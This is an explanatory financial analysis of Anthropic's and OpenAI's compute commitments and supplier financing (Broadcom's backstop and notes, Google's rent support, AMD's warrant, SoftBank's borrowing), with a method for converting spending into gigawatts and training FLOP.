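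Amazon's minimum is nearly as large as Google's but covers ten years. Sean spreads each minimum evenly over the years of its contract and gets about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. The Microsoft commitment began as a $30 billion Azure order in November 2025, according to AllMind, and had grown by half before the first payments came due.

SpaceX's figure needs the most care. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). That comes to about $45 billion over three years. By October, further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expects the monthly bill to reach about $3.1 billion in December. At that rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $37 billion a year, more than its average yearly minimum commitments to Google, Amazon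 and Microsoft combined.

But either company can end the SpaceX agreements during the first half of 2027. Even at the full rate, the nine months from October 2026 to June 2027 would cost less than $28 billion. Anthropic's firm obligation to SpaceX is therefore under a quarter of the $120.5 billion in the filing, while its obligation to Google is at least the full $121.3 billion listed there.

Anthropic also has commitments to smaller suppliers. It agreed to pay the British company Nscale $45 billion over six years for capacity in West Virginia, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has also committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, an American internet company. That figure comes from Akamai's filings, and Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai.

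Cape Fear Advisors compared the prospectus with everything Anthropic's partners filed in 2026. It found eighteen relationships. Both sides named only four of them, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Alphabet calls Anthropic "a private company", and SpaceX's quarterly report calls it "Customer B". A full list therefore requires matching amounts and dates, as well as names, across several companies' filings.

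### Anthropic Direct

Under an ordinary cloud contract, Amazon or Google owns and runs the machines and charges Anthropic for using them. Under the arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic instead leases chips itself and places them in data centres that partners build and run for it.

A partner first secures land and power and gets Anthropic to sign a long lease, which the partner can then borrow against to pay for construction. Anthropic leases the chips later, when the building is nearly ready. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) shows how little of the cost appears in Anthropic's capital spending. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The company doesn't say how many of those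 leases belong to Anthropic Direct.

Fluidstack develops and operates sites for Anthropic. In another deal, announced in August, the Australian investment group Macquarie and the Singaporean state fund GIC pay for new American data centres, which Anthropic rents (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). Forlini puts the rent for the chips at $125.2 billion over a five-year lease, before interest. Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, will also lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

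Committing to the building first makes sense because data centres and power connections take longer to arrange than chips. Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so it can wait until the building is finished to choose the chip that offers the best value. It also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin and relies less on companies that sell competing models.

In exchange, Anthropic takes on risks that a cloud company would otherwise bear. Some of its power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, compared with five for its Broadcom leases. Some planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel with no cap on the price. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre company's power purchases. If demand for AI falls, a leasing company can take back its chips and rent them to someone else,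 but a gas plant built for one remote campus is much harder to reuse.

Forlini dates Anthropic's first agreements for this programme to around 30 September 2026. That can't be right if the programme includes the Macquarie deal. Anthropic has also said that its first such data centre opened this year, which would have required contracts well before September.

### Why the published totals differ

Vaughan, in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $530 billion. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion. Mowshowitz and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, both give about $800 billion. These figures all date from within a few months of one another. Global Data Center Hub's account of the October filing contains the information needed to reconcile most of them.

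| Date | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet started | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $54.6 billion | $50.2 billion | $104.8 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $265.6 billion | $321.4 billion | $587.0 billion |
| Filing of 2 November 2026 | Combined with leases | Combined with purchases | $895.4 billion |
| Filing of 10 November 2026 | Combined with leases | Combined with purchases | $900.9 billion |

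The largest differences arise because the figures come from different dates. After June, Anthropic signed or amended agreements that added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. Including these brings the June total to $832 billion, close to the $800 billion that Mowshowitz and Downing took from the October filing. New contracts in the autumn could account for most of the remaining $69 billion.

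The $832 billion is only a rough check, because Global Data Center Hub warns that the October figures overlap. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, signs a $10 billion contract in May and enlarges it to $12 billion in August. A list of its contracts at the end of June shows $10 billion, and a list of contracts signed or amended since then may show the full $12 billion. Adding the two would give $22 billion, although Alder owes only $12 billion. The November totals are safer because Anthropic calculated them itself.

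Leases explain much of the rest. In June, counting only purchase commitments would have given less than half of the combined total. Vaughan's $530 billion covers only data-centre leases, so it leaves out purchases. If it describes roughly the same date as the November filings, about $370 billion of the $900.9 billion is for purchases. That is plausible, because the three large cloud contracts alone come to $276.2 billion.

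Forlini's total is based on a misreading. Forlini reports that Anthropic signed a $417 billion compute deal with various providers on 31 December 2025, then adds the $125 billion to $150 billion estimate for later TPU capacity. But Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to about $105 billion on that date, so they can't have included a $417 billion deal. The $417 billion probably comes from a note to the annual accounts about contracts signed *after* 31 December. Forlini's total leaves out older commitments and includes an estimate that Anthropic keeps separate.

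The $900.9 billion total isn't exactly what Anthropic must pay. It is unclear how much of the SpaceX contracts it includes. If it includes the full $120.5 billion, removing the part Anthropic could cancel would lower the total to roughly $810 billion. Adding the top of the TPU estimate to the published figure would raise it to about $1.05 trillion. An article that gives either number could be correct if it explains what it counted.

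The supplier figures don't add up to the total either. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale, Akamai and the five-year chip lease come to $578.5 billion, even with SpaceX at its maximum. At least $322 billion, more than a third of the total, must be for something else. Long leases on buildings and contracts for power are the most likely explanation.

### When the bills arrive

Anthropic expects to pay $451.6 billion, about half of the total, before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes. After the first twelve months, payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. From 2031 the average drops to about $30 billion, though new contracts will surely add to it.

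Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. To pay $117 billion a year at that ratio, it would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, three times the third-quarter rate. It could pay with less revenue by drawing on its savings or by spending a larger share of revenue on compute for a while. In the first half of 2025, its compute and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue.

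Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company planned its purchases around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it could pay even if revenue grew more slowly than in about nine out of ten of the outcomes it foresaw. This is some reassurance, but Anthropic's commitments have grown more than eightfold since then. Outsiders can't tell whether the new contracts meet the same standard, because Anthropic hasn't published the underlying forecast.

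### What Amazon and Google have put in

Amazon and Google have been investing in Anthropic since 2023, and both have promised more money on conditions.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested before the listing | $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| Bought at the listing | None | About $10 billion |
| Still available to Anthropic | Up to $15 billion | Up to about $10 billion |
| What releases the rest | Milestones for computing capacity | Revenue targets and terms of certain compute contracts |
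| Share of Anthropic after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Anthropic's minimum purchases | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion |

Amazon's $18 billion investment consists of $8 billion of convertible notes and $10 billion of Series G and H shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon had therefore paid $10 billion of the $25 billion it offered in April. The other $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones under the companies' commercial agreements, so Amazon's investment grows along with its sales to Anthropic.

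Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and the other $13 billion came from separate investments. The March agreement also lets Anthropic ask for up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. Google had an option to buy shares alongside the listing, and using it reduced that $20 billion by up to $10 billion.

Google can delay some of the remaining money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses its targets. Anthropic says it has beaten them in the past. But this condition makes Google's promise poor insurance, because the money could be delayed just when weak sales had left Anthropic short of cash.

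The stakes come from the final prospectus, which *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises. They are slightly lower than some earlier projections, and they depend on which shares are counted. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of about 13.3 billion, but the $1.5 trillion valuation is based on about 18 billion. The larger count evidently includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those for staff awards and Amazon's remaining notes. If those shares are included, Amazon owns about 11% and Google about 10%.

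Amazon would hold 23.6% of the shares if all its notes converted. Its agreement with Anthropic prevents them from converting if that would take Amazon above 12%, so $6.2 billion of the original loans remain outstanding. Amazon can waive the limit but chose not to for the listing. The 14.6% figure is above the limit, which suggests that the contract uses the broader share count.

Altogether, Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, or 22% of the $231.3 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with them. Most of the money for those purchases has to come from customers and other investors. At the listing price, their shares in Anthropic were worth about $308 billion, a gain of about $257 billion. That is more than Anthropic's minimum payments to them, even before subtracting the cost of supplying the computing.

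Other suppliers have joined them as shareholders. Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the chipmakers Micron and TSMC took part in the $26 billion private placement that accompanied the listing, as did Google. The placement raises Anthropic's total proceeds from the listing to about $118 billion.

### Supplier, shareholder, reseller and competitor

Amazon earns money from Anthropic in several ways. Suppose a bank spends $100 on Claude through its Amazon cloud account. Amazon keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, which uses some of it to rent Amazon's chips. If Anthropic makes a profit on the sale, Amazon also benefits as a shareholder. But if Amazon persuades the bank to use Nova, its own family of models, it keeps the full $100. Google is in the same position with its Gemini models.

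Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The share for the first nine months was 44%, so it fell to about 40% in the third quarter. One quarter is too little to show that Anthropic is becoming less reliant on its resellers, since direct sales may have been only temporarily strong.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It warns that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first or favour other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon and Microsoft both own shares in OpenAI. The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and may learn enough about its operations to improve their competing products. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these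 partnerships as chair of the FTC, told *Axios* that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

Companies list possible harms in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not evidence that a supplier has mistreated Anthropic. Amazon also has a strong reason not to withhold chips from Anthropic, because doing so would put its own investment at risk. It valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic must spend with it over ten years. Microsoft has less reason to protect Anthropic, since it has invested far less in the company and owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

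Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no votes, so they can't outvote Anthropic's founders or choose its directors. The shares generally gain votes if Amazon or Google sells them to an unrelated buyer. Until then, the two companies' influence comes from the supply contracts, the conditions on future funding and the marketplaces. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic defines principal shareholders and related parties in its prospectus by their voting shares, so its largest business partners don't appear in the sections where a reader would normally look for them.

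## How to trace supplier money and supplier-backed debt

Amazon and Google have financed Anthropic mainly with cash, by buying its shares and making it loans that convert into shares. A supplier can also help a developer without paying anything upfront. It can promise to cover a lender's losses, accept an IOU instead of rent, or give the developer some of its own shares as a discount. A diagram with a box for each company and an arrow for each payment can make such a deal easier to understand. It should show who pays cash, who receives it, who owns the chips, and who loses money if the developer stops paying.

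### How Anthropic leases Google's chips

Broadcom (2026) announced on 9 June that Apollo and Blackstone would lead a $35 billion financing of more than a gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic. Broadcom did not mention that it had agreed to provide a backstop, a promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Epoch AI described the whole arrangement in August.

The lenders lend $34.5 billion to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for a single transaction. Apollo's Atlas SP unit created it, according to Quartz (2026). The vehicle buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.

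| Company | What it puts in | What it gets | What it loses if Anthropic stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Up to $34.5 billion in cash | Interest and repayment | Whatever a sale of the racks and Broadcom don't cover |
| Apollo | The vehicle's equity and some of the loans | Interest, and what is left after the debts | Its equity, before any lender loses money |
| The vehicle | Payment for the racks | Ownership of the racks, and rent | Its income |
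| Google | Chips | Cash from the sale | Future sales and the value of its Anthropic shares |
| Broadcom | Chip design and the backstop | Income from the chips | Up to about $29 billion |
| Anthropic | Five years of rent | Use of the racks | The racks |

Some companies appear in the drawing more than once. Apollo, for example, owns the riskiest part of the vehicle and also lends to it on the safest terms. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that holding several roles scatters the disclosures, because each role has its own reporting rules.

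The lenders have committed the $34.5 billion but release it in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt grows roughly in step with the equipment they could sell after a default. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) stressed that the loan isn't on Anthropic's balance sheet. But Anthropic still has to pay the rent that repays it, and its $900.9 billion of commitments probably include that rent, so adding the $34.5 billion to that total would count the same payments twice.

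### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

The vehicle has three classes of lender. The A1 class supplies $6 billion at one percentage point above the yield on US government bonds, and the A2 class supplies $24 billion at 5.75%. Broadcom's backstop protects both. The B class supplies $4.5 billion at 8.5% without that protection, and the vehicle repays it only after A1 and A2.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Suppose it chooses a sale while the vehicle still owes the full $34.5 billion. Leaving out interest and selling costs, the losses depend on the price of used TPUs:

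| Racks sell for | A1 and A2 receive from the sale | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lose | B loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $30 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The last row uses the $29 billion limit on Broadcom's exposure that Epoch AI cites from press reports. Quartz says Broadcom covers the full balance of the A1 and A2 notes. Both could be right in practice, since Anthropic may have repaid $1 billion of that debt by the time the last racks arrive.

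Broadcom's promise would probably cost it most when it could least afford to pay. Anthropic is most likely to default during an AI slump, when other developers would also be giving up chips and used racks would sell for little. Broadcom would also be losing new orders then.

### Why the interest-rate gap is an upper bound

A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than B lenders do, which saves the vehicle $660 million a year on $24 billion. The saving reflects both Broadcom's backstop, which only A2 lenders have, and the fact that A2 lenders get their money back before B lenders do.

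If A2 lenders were still repaid first but had no backstop, they would have wanted more than 5.75% but less than the 8.5% accepted by lenders who are repaid after them. If they had settled for 7%, the backstop would be worth 1.25 points to them, or $300 million a year, and their repayment priority would account for the other 1.5 points. Nobody outside the deal knows the true split, so the full 2.75-point gap is an upper limit on the backstop's value to A2 lenders.

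The backstop may be worth more than that to Anthropic. The 8.5% rate attracted $4.5 billion without protection, but borrowing all $34.5 billion that way would have required many more lenders to bet on Anthropic, and the last of them might have demanded 10% or refused altogether.

As Epoch AI says, the B class is evidence that investors will lend against Anthropic's own promises, but that class provided only 13% of the debt. The deal is much better evidence that investors will lend to a developer when a richer supplier shares the risk.

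### Google's support for the data-centre rent

Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for the racks. Fluidstack will rent these data centres and supply them to Anthropic. Epoch AI lists them by critical IT load, the power available to the computing equipment.

| Site | Developer | Critical IT load | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
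| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

The building is financed much as the chips are. Lenders pay for construction, the project company owns the building, and the rent repays the loan. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Meta gave a comparable guarantee for its Hyperion site, but Meta is itself the tenant there.

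Until the buildings at Lake Mariner are finished, lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has promised to fund completion. When each building opens, Fluidstack starts paying rent on a ten-year lease and Google's support begins. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for this commitment.

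Lake Mariner's lenders charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders, even though Google is larger than Broadcom. Epoch AI thinks the lenders are pricing in possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support. Lake Mariner has no unprotected class of debt, which makes it impossible to calculate even an upper bound on the value of Google's support.

If Anthropic failed, Google's shares in it would fall in value, Google would lose a major buyer of chips and cloud services, and it might have to pay rent on data centres nobody needed. Looking at only one of these losses understates how much Google now depends on Anthropic.

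### Broadcom's notes in place of rent

Broadcom has promised to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion in the form of notes. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the notes can only cover the quarterly rent an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom for equipment. Broadcom accepts a note in place of a rent payment, without handing over any cash, and Anthropic pays later with interest.

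The interest rate is normally 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and interest compounds quarterly. At 9%, a $1 billion rent payment deferred in this way would grow to about $1.09 billion after one year. If the note ran for five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion, or $1.90 billion at the higher rate.

Broadcom takes more risk per dollar on the notes than on the backstop. Under the backstop, other lenders supply the cash, and the sale of the racks reduces the loss before Broadcom pays. Broadcom is itself the lender on the notes. It has already supplied the equipment, and for that quarter's rent it holds only Anthropic's promise to pay.

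The 9% rate is close to the 8.5% that B lenders charge, so Broadcom doesn't seem to be winning orders with unusually cheap credit. Anthropic also has little reason to use the notes while it has more than $200 billion in cash, so they are more useful as insurance against a bad year.

### AMD's shares for OpenAI

In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a discount in the form of a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them.

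OpenAI has to earn the shares by buying chips. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI earns the first batch once AMD has delivered one gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and can earn the full amount only after purchases reach six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last batch. AMD blacked out most of the schedule in the public copy. The warrant expires in October 2030.

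At $600 a share, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each of the six gigawatts. That would be a discount of about 42% on the $38 billion it typically costs to build and equip a gigawatt of data centres. AMD would provide the discount in shares rather than cash, so its existing shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company, but only if their own shares had risen a great deal.

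The warrant is a reward for buying chips, described in the contract as a "material inducement" to sign the supply agreement. The companies agreed to treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes. OpenAI can eventually sell the shares on the stock market and spend the proceeds on more chips, in which case outside investors would provide the cash.

AMD has less at risk than Nvidia if OpenAI fails, because Nvidia has already invested $30 billion in OpenAI. If OpenAI stops buying AMD's chips, it earns no more AMD shares. AMD's main risk is preparing for orders that never come, because OpenAI made a binding commitment to only the first gigawatt. Luke James, writing for Tom's Hardware, instead describes OpenAI as committed to all six gigawatts.

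### SoftBank's borrowed stake in OpenAI

SoftBank invested its own borrowed money in OpenAI, so the drawing needs another row of boxes for its lenders. In March 2026 five banks agreed to lend it up to $40 billion for a year without collateral, mainly to fund its $30 billion share of the spring round (SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). SoftBank then replaced this bridge loan with longer-term debt, including:

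- A $10 billion loan in August, with SoftBank's OpenAI shares as collateral. An earlier version had stalled, and Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*, reports that SoftBank then offered banks a corporate guarantee.
- An $11.87 billion two-year loan in September from around 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026).
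- The $11 billion of September bonds that funded its October payment, at rates of up to 9.75%. Alphabet had offered 5.2% a month earlier on a bond of similar length, as AsiaOne's *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026) notes.

SoftBank's financing costs more than doubled to 462 billion yen, or about $2.9 billion, in the quarter to September. 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that SoftBank is relying on its investments to gain more than it pays in interest. SoftBank breaks even on money it borrowed at 9.75% only if OpenAI's shares rise by almost a tenth every year.

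So far they have risen much faster. Alex Clavel, who runs SoftBank's investment arm, called the rate "very reasonable" given OpenAI's rise and said the company preferred borrowing to selling assets it expected to appreciate. But the latest gain is only on paper, and it is based on a price at which OpenAI has struggled to find buyers. David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, compared SoftBank to a roulette player who once spread bets across the table and now bets everything on red or black.

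SoftBank could run into trouble even if OpenAI paid all its bills. Under the August loan, lenders may be able to demand more cash as collateral or early repayment, according to 金融界's *为投OpenAI“借新还旧” 软银寻求再获100亿美元贷款* (2026). The exact triggers aren't public, but a fall in OpenAI's valuation is a likely one. SoftBank has also borrowed about $25 billion against its shares in the chip designer Arm. A slump in AI shares could bring demands from both groups of lenders at once, and SoftBank might have to sell assets at low prices.

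Some of the money can also return to SoftBank. SoftBank can buy OpenAI shares with borrowed money, and OpenAI can use some of that money to pay rent to SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary in which OpenAI is also an investor. Nvidia has promised to invest $3 billion in SB Energy too, and presumably wants the sites to use its chips.

### How to test a charge of circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier's investment returns to it as payment for its products. This worries investors because it can make demand look larger than it is. The drawing shows whether money could travel in a circle, but working out how much does so requires figures for outside money too.

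Suppose a chipmaker called Birch buys $2 billion of shares in Alder, the hypothetical developer. In the same year, Alder's accounts look like this:

| Money in | | Money out | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | $4 billion | Birch's chips | $5 billion |
| Other investors | $1 billion | Salaries and other costs | $2 billion |
| Birch | $2 billion | | |

Birch reports $5 billion of sales to Alder. Alder's money all went into the same bank account, so nobody can tell which dollars paid for the chips. A critic can argue that Birch funded $2 billion of the sales. Birch can answer that Alder received $5 billion from customers and other investors, enough to pay for every chip, and that Birch's money went to Alder's salaries.

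Subtracting Birch's investment from its sales is more useful. Birch took in $3 billion more from Alder than it paid out, and that money, which equals 60% of the sales, must have come from outsiders. For the other $2 billion of sales, Birch ended up with Alder shares, which could prove valuable or worthless depending on how Alder does.

Even the $3 billion is not all customer demand. Only $4 billion of the $7 billion came from customers, so if investors stopped buying shares, Alder would have to cut its spending by $3 billion. Its customers might also include Birch itself, or start-ups spending their investors' money. The best test comes the next year, when Birch invests nothing. If Alder's customers pay $7 billion and Alder buys the same number of chips, the original demand was real. If Alder cuts its order to $3 billion, Birch had been paying for part of its own sales.

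In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's customers could have paid for at most half of its compute and infrastructure costs. A year later, those costs were about $9 billion, or 55% of its $16.3 billion of revenue, so customers could have paid them in full and left about $7 billion for other expenses. A little of that revenue should be excluded because it came from suppliers. Zinner notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products.

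OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 exceeds its forecast revenue by about $15 billion, so at least that much has to come from investors or lenders. Amazon and Nvidia alone paid it $80 billion this year. Amazon's $50 billion would cover about three years of OpenAI's average payments under its Amazon contract. The charge of circular financing is therefore much stronger against OpenAI's deals than against Anthropic's current ones, although most of OpenAI's compute spending so far has gone to Microsoft, which made most of its investment years ago.

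Cash flows also may not show all the money that returns to a supplier. When Amazon's remaining $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Zinner describes this as a "set-off". Amazon would then recover its investment without any payment that a reader could trace.

Broadcom's backstop doesn't fit the definition, because outside lenders supply the cash for the racks. It can still lead to sales that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so a test for circular cash alone would miss it.

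### The comparison with telecoms around 2000

Critics compare these deals with those of the late 1990s, when telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent new telephone and internet carriers money to buy their equipment. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one carrier, Winstar, which went bankrupt in 2001. As carriers failed, the equipment makers lost the loans and the customers, and had to compete with used equipment from the bankruptcies.

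Broadcom is the closest match today. In The Information's *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, Dakin Campbell and Valida Pau call the backstop a risky way to increase sales and note that Nvidia has used similar methods but has far more money to absorb losses.

Broadcom could lose up to $71 billion, counting the $29 billion limit on the backstop and the $42 billion of notes. That exceeds the $63 billion of AI revenue that Mizuho analysts expected it to receive from Anthropic in 2026 and 2027 combined, according to James. The comparison overstates the danger, since Broadcom is unlikely to reach both maximums at once and the estimate dates from the spring. But a default at the wrong time could cost it a large part of what it had earned.

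Chips are also worse collateral than much of what the carriers bought. Fibre-optic cable stays useful for decades, and later internet companies used what the failed carriers had laid. AI chips may be worth little after five or six years, so lenders can't wait long for demand to recover.

The usual reply is that end customers now pay for the product. Many carriers built networks years before there was enough traffic to fill them, whereas Anthropic's revenue already exceeds its compute bill. The high prices it paid for short-term computing in the third quarter also suggest that capacity was scarce. This reply is good for Anthropic at present but weaker for OpenAI. Current sales are also little evidence of demand for the data centres due to open in 2028 and later, which neither company's current customers have promised to use.

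Anthropic attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance. The improvement could reverse if growth slows after even larger orders, because those fixed costs would take up more of its revenue.

The critics' case would be stronger if developers cut orders as soon as suppliers stopped investing, or if chips sat idle while suppliers reported record sales. Falling prices for used chips would also strengthen it, because they would raise the likely losses on every backstop. Anthropic's use of the Broadcom notes is especially worth watching, because a company with plenty of cash wouldn't normally defer its rent at 9%.

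Evidence that lenders needed less help from suppliers would support the reply. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion to protect the same 87% of it. Broadcom can't credibly promise that much. If the platform grows as planned, lenders will have to take much more of the risk themselves, and the rates they charge on unprotected debt will show how far they trust the developers' customers to keep paying.

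## How to convert money into computing power and training runs

Two developers can each spend $10 billion on compute and train very different amounts of AI with it. One may buy chips that last for years while the other rents them for a few months, and one may use most of its chips to serve customers. Five steps lead from a sum of money to the size of a training run:

1. Gigawatts = dollars ÷ cost per gigawatt
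2. Chips = watts ÷ watts per chip
3. Peak speed = chips × operations per second per chip
4. Useful speed = peak speed × utilisation
5. Size of the run = useful speed × seconds

The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Researchers use the total to compare training runs on different chips.

### Dollars to gigawatts

The cost per gigawatt depends on whether the developer buys or rents. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 billion buys about 26 megawatts, which the developer can use for years. At its figure for annual cost, $8.5 billion per gigawatt, $1 billion rents about 118 megawatts for one year, or fewer megawatts once the supplier takes a profit.

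Other estimates of the purchase price are higher, such as the $50 billion or more that Parekh (2026) uses in *AI*. The financing of Anthropic's projects provides a check. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and Epoch AI counts $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 gigawatts of data centres, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Together that is about $45 billion per gigawatt of server power, almost the same as the $44 billion Epoch AI gives as typical. The match is partly luck, because the sum treats the chips as exactly one gigawatt when they amount to somewhat more, and it leaves out the money the site developers put in themselves.

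Contract totals convert into computing power much less reliably. According to a tally by *The Information*, cited by Parekh, Amazon and Google account for 11 gigawatts of Anthropic's capacity and more than $300 billion over roughly ten years. At Epoch AI's rate, one gigawatt would cost $85 billion over ten years, so $300 billion would pay for only about 3.5 gigawatts for the whole period. Either much of the capacity arrives late or Anthropic will pay far more than the minimum.

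In the same tally, the smaller cloud companies Lambda and Nscale supply at least 460 megawatts over six years for $80 billion. That is $29 billion per gigawatt a year, more than three times Epoch AI's cost figure. Anthropic may be paying extra for early delivery, but a gap this wide suggests that the 460 megawatts leaves out some of the capacity. Calculating a contract's cost per gigawatt requires its delivery schedule as well as its gigawatt figure.

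### Gigawatts to a training run

Nvidia's GB200 systems hold 72 AI chips in a rack that draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Storage and networking outside the rack raise this to around 2 kilowatts. Cooling and a reserve for peak demand can bring it to 2.5 kilowatts if the gigawatt figure covers the whole site.

According to Nvidia's specifications, each chip can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, about two and a half times as many as the older H100. It can perform twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which developers increasingly use for part of a training run.

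Chips don't reach these speeds in practice because they wait for data from memory and from one another, and a run on hundreds of thousands of chips also loses time whenever some fail. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful calculation, and 15% to 35% is a reasonable range for a large run. It differs from the 71% load in Epoch AI's electricity model because a chip waiting for data still draws power.

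Here is the calculation for one gigawatt running for 100 days:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 2.5 kW | 2.0 kW |
| Chips | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Peak operations per second, each chip | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Peak operations per second, all chips | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Utilisation | 15% | 35% |
| Useful operations per second | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 8.75 × 10²⁰ |
| Seconds in 100 days | 8.64 million | 8.64 million |
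| Size of the run | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The high figure is almost six times the low one, mostly because of differences in utilisation and number format. The cost is the same in both columns, about $2.3 billion for 100 days at $8.5 billion a year. So a developer with good engineers may get several times as much training from the same money as one without them.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Epoch AI's largest estimate in 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. In 100 days, the gigawatt in the example could do between 2.6 and 15 times as much computation as Grok 4's training run. Some newer models have probably used more than Grok 4, but developers rarely publish the figures needed to tell.

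A developer with more compute doesn't always train a bigger model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is within the range of the example. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, the model before it. Training runs had become small compared with the compute OpenAI had available, and Epoch AI expected them to grow again with GPT-6.

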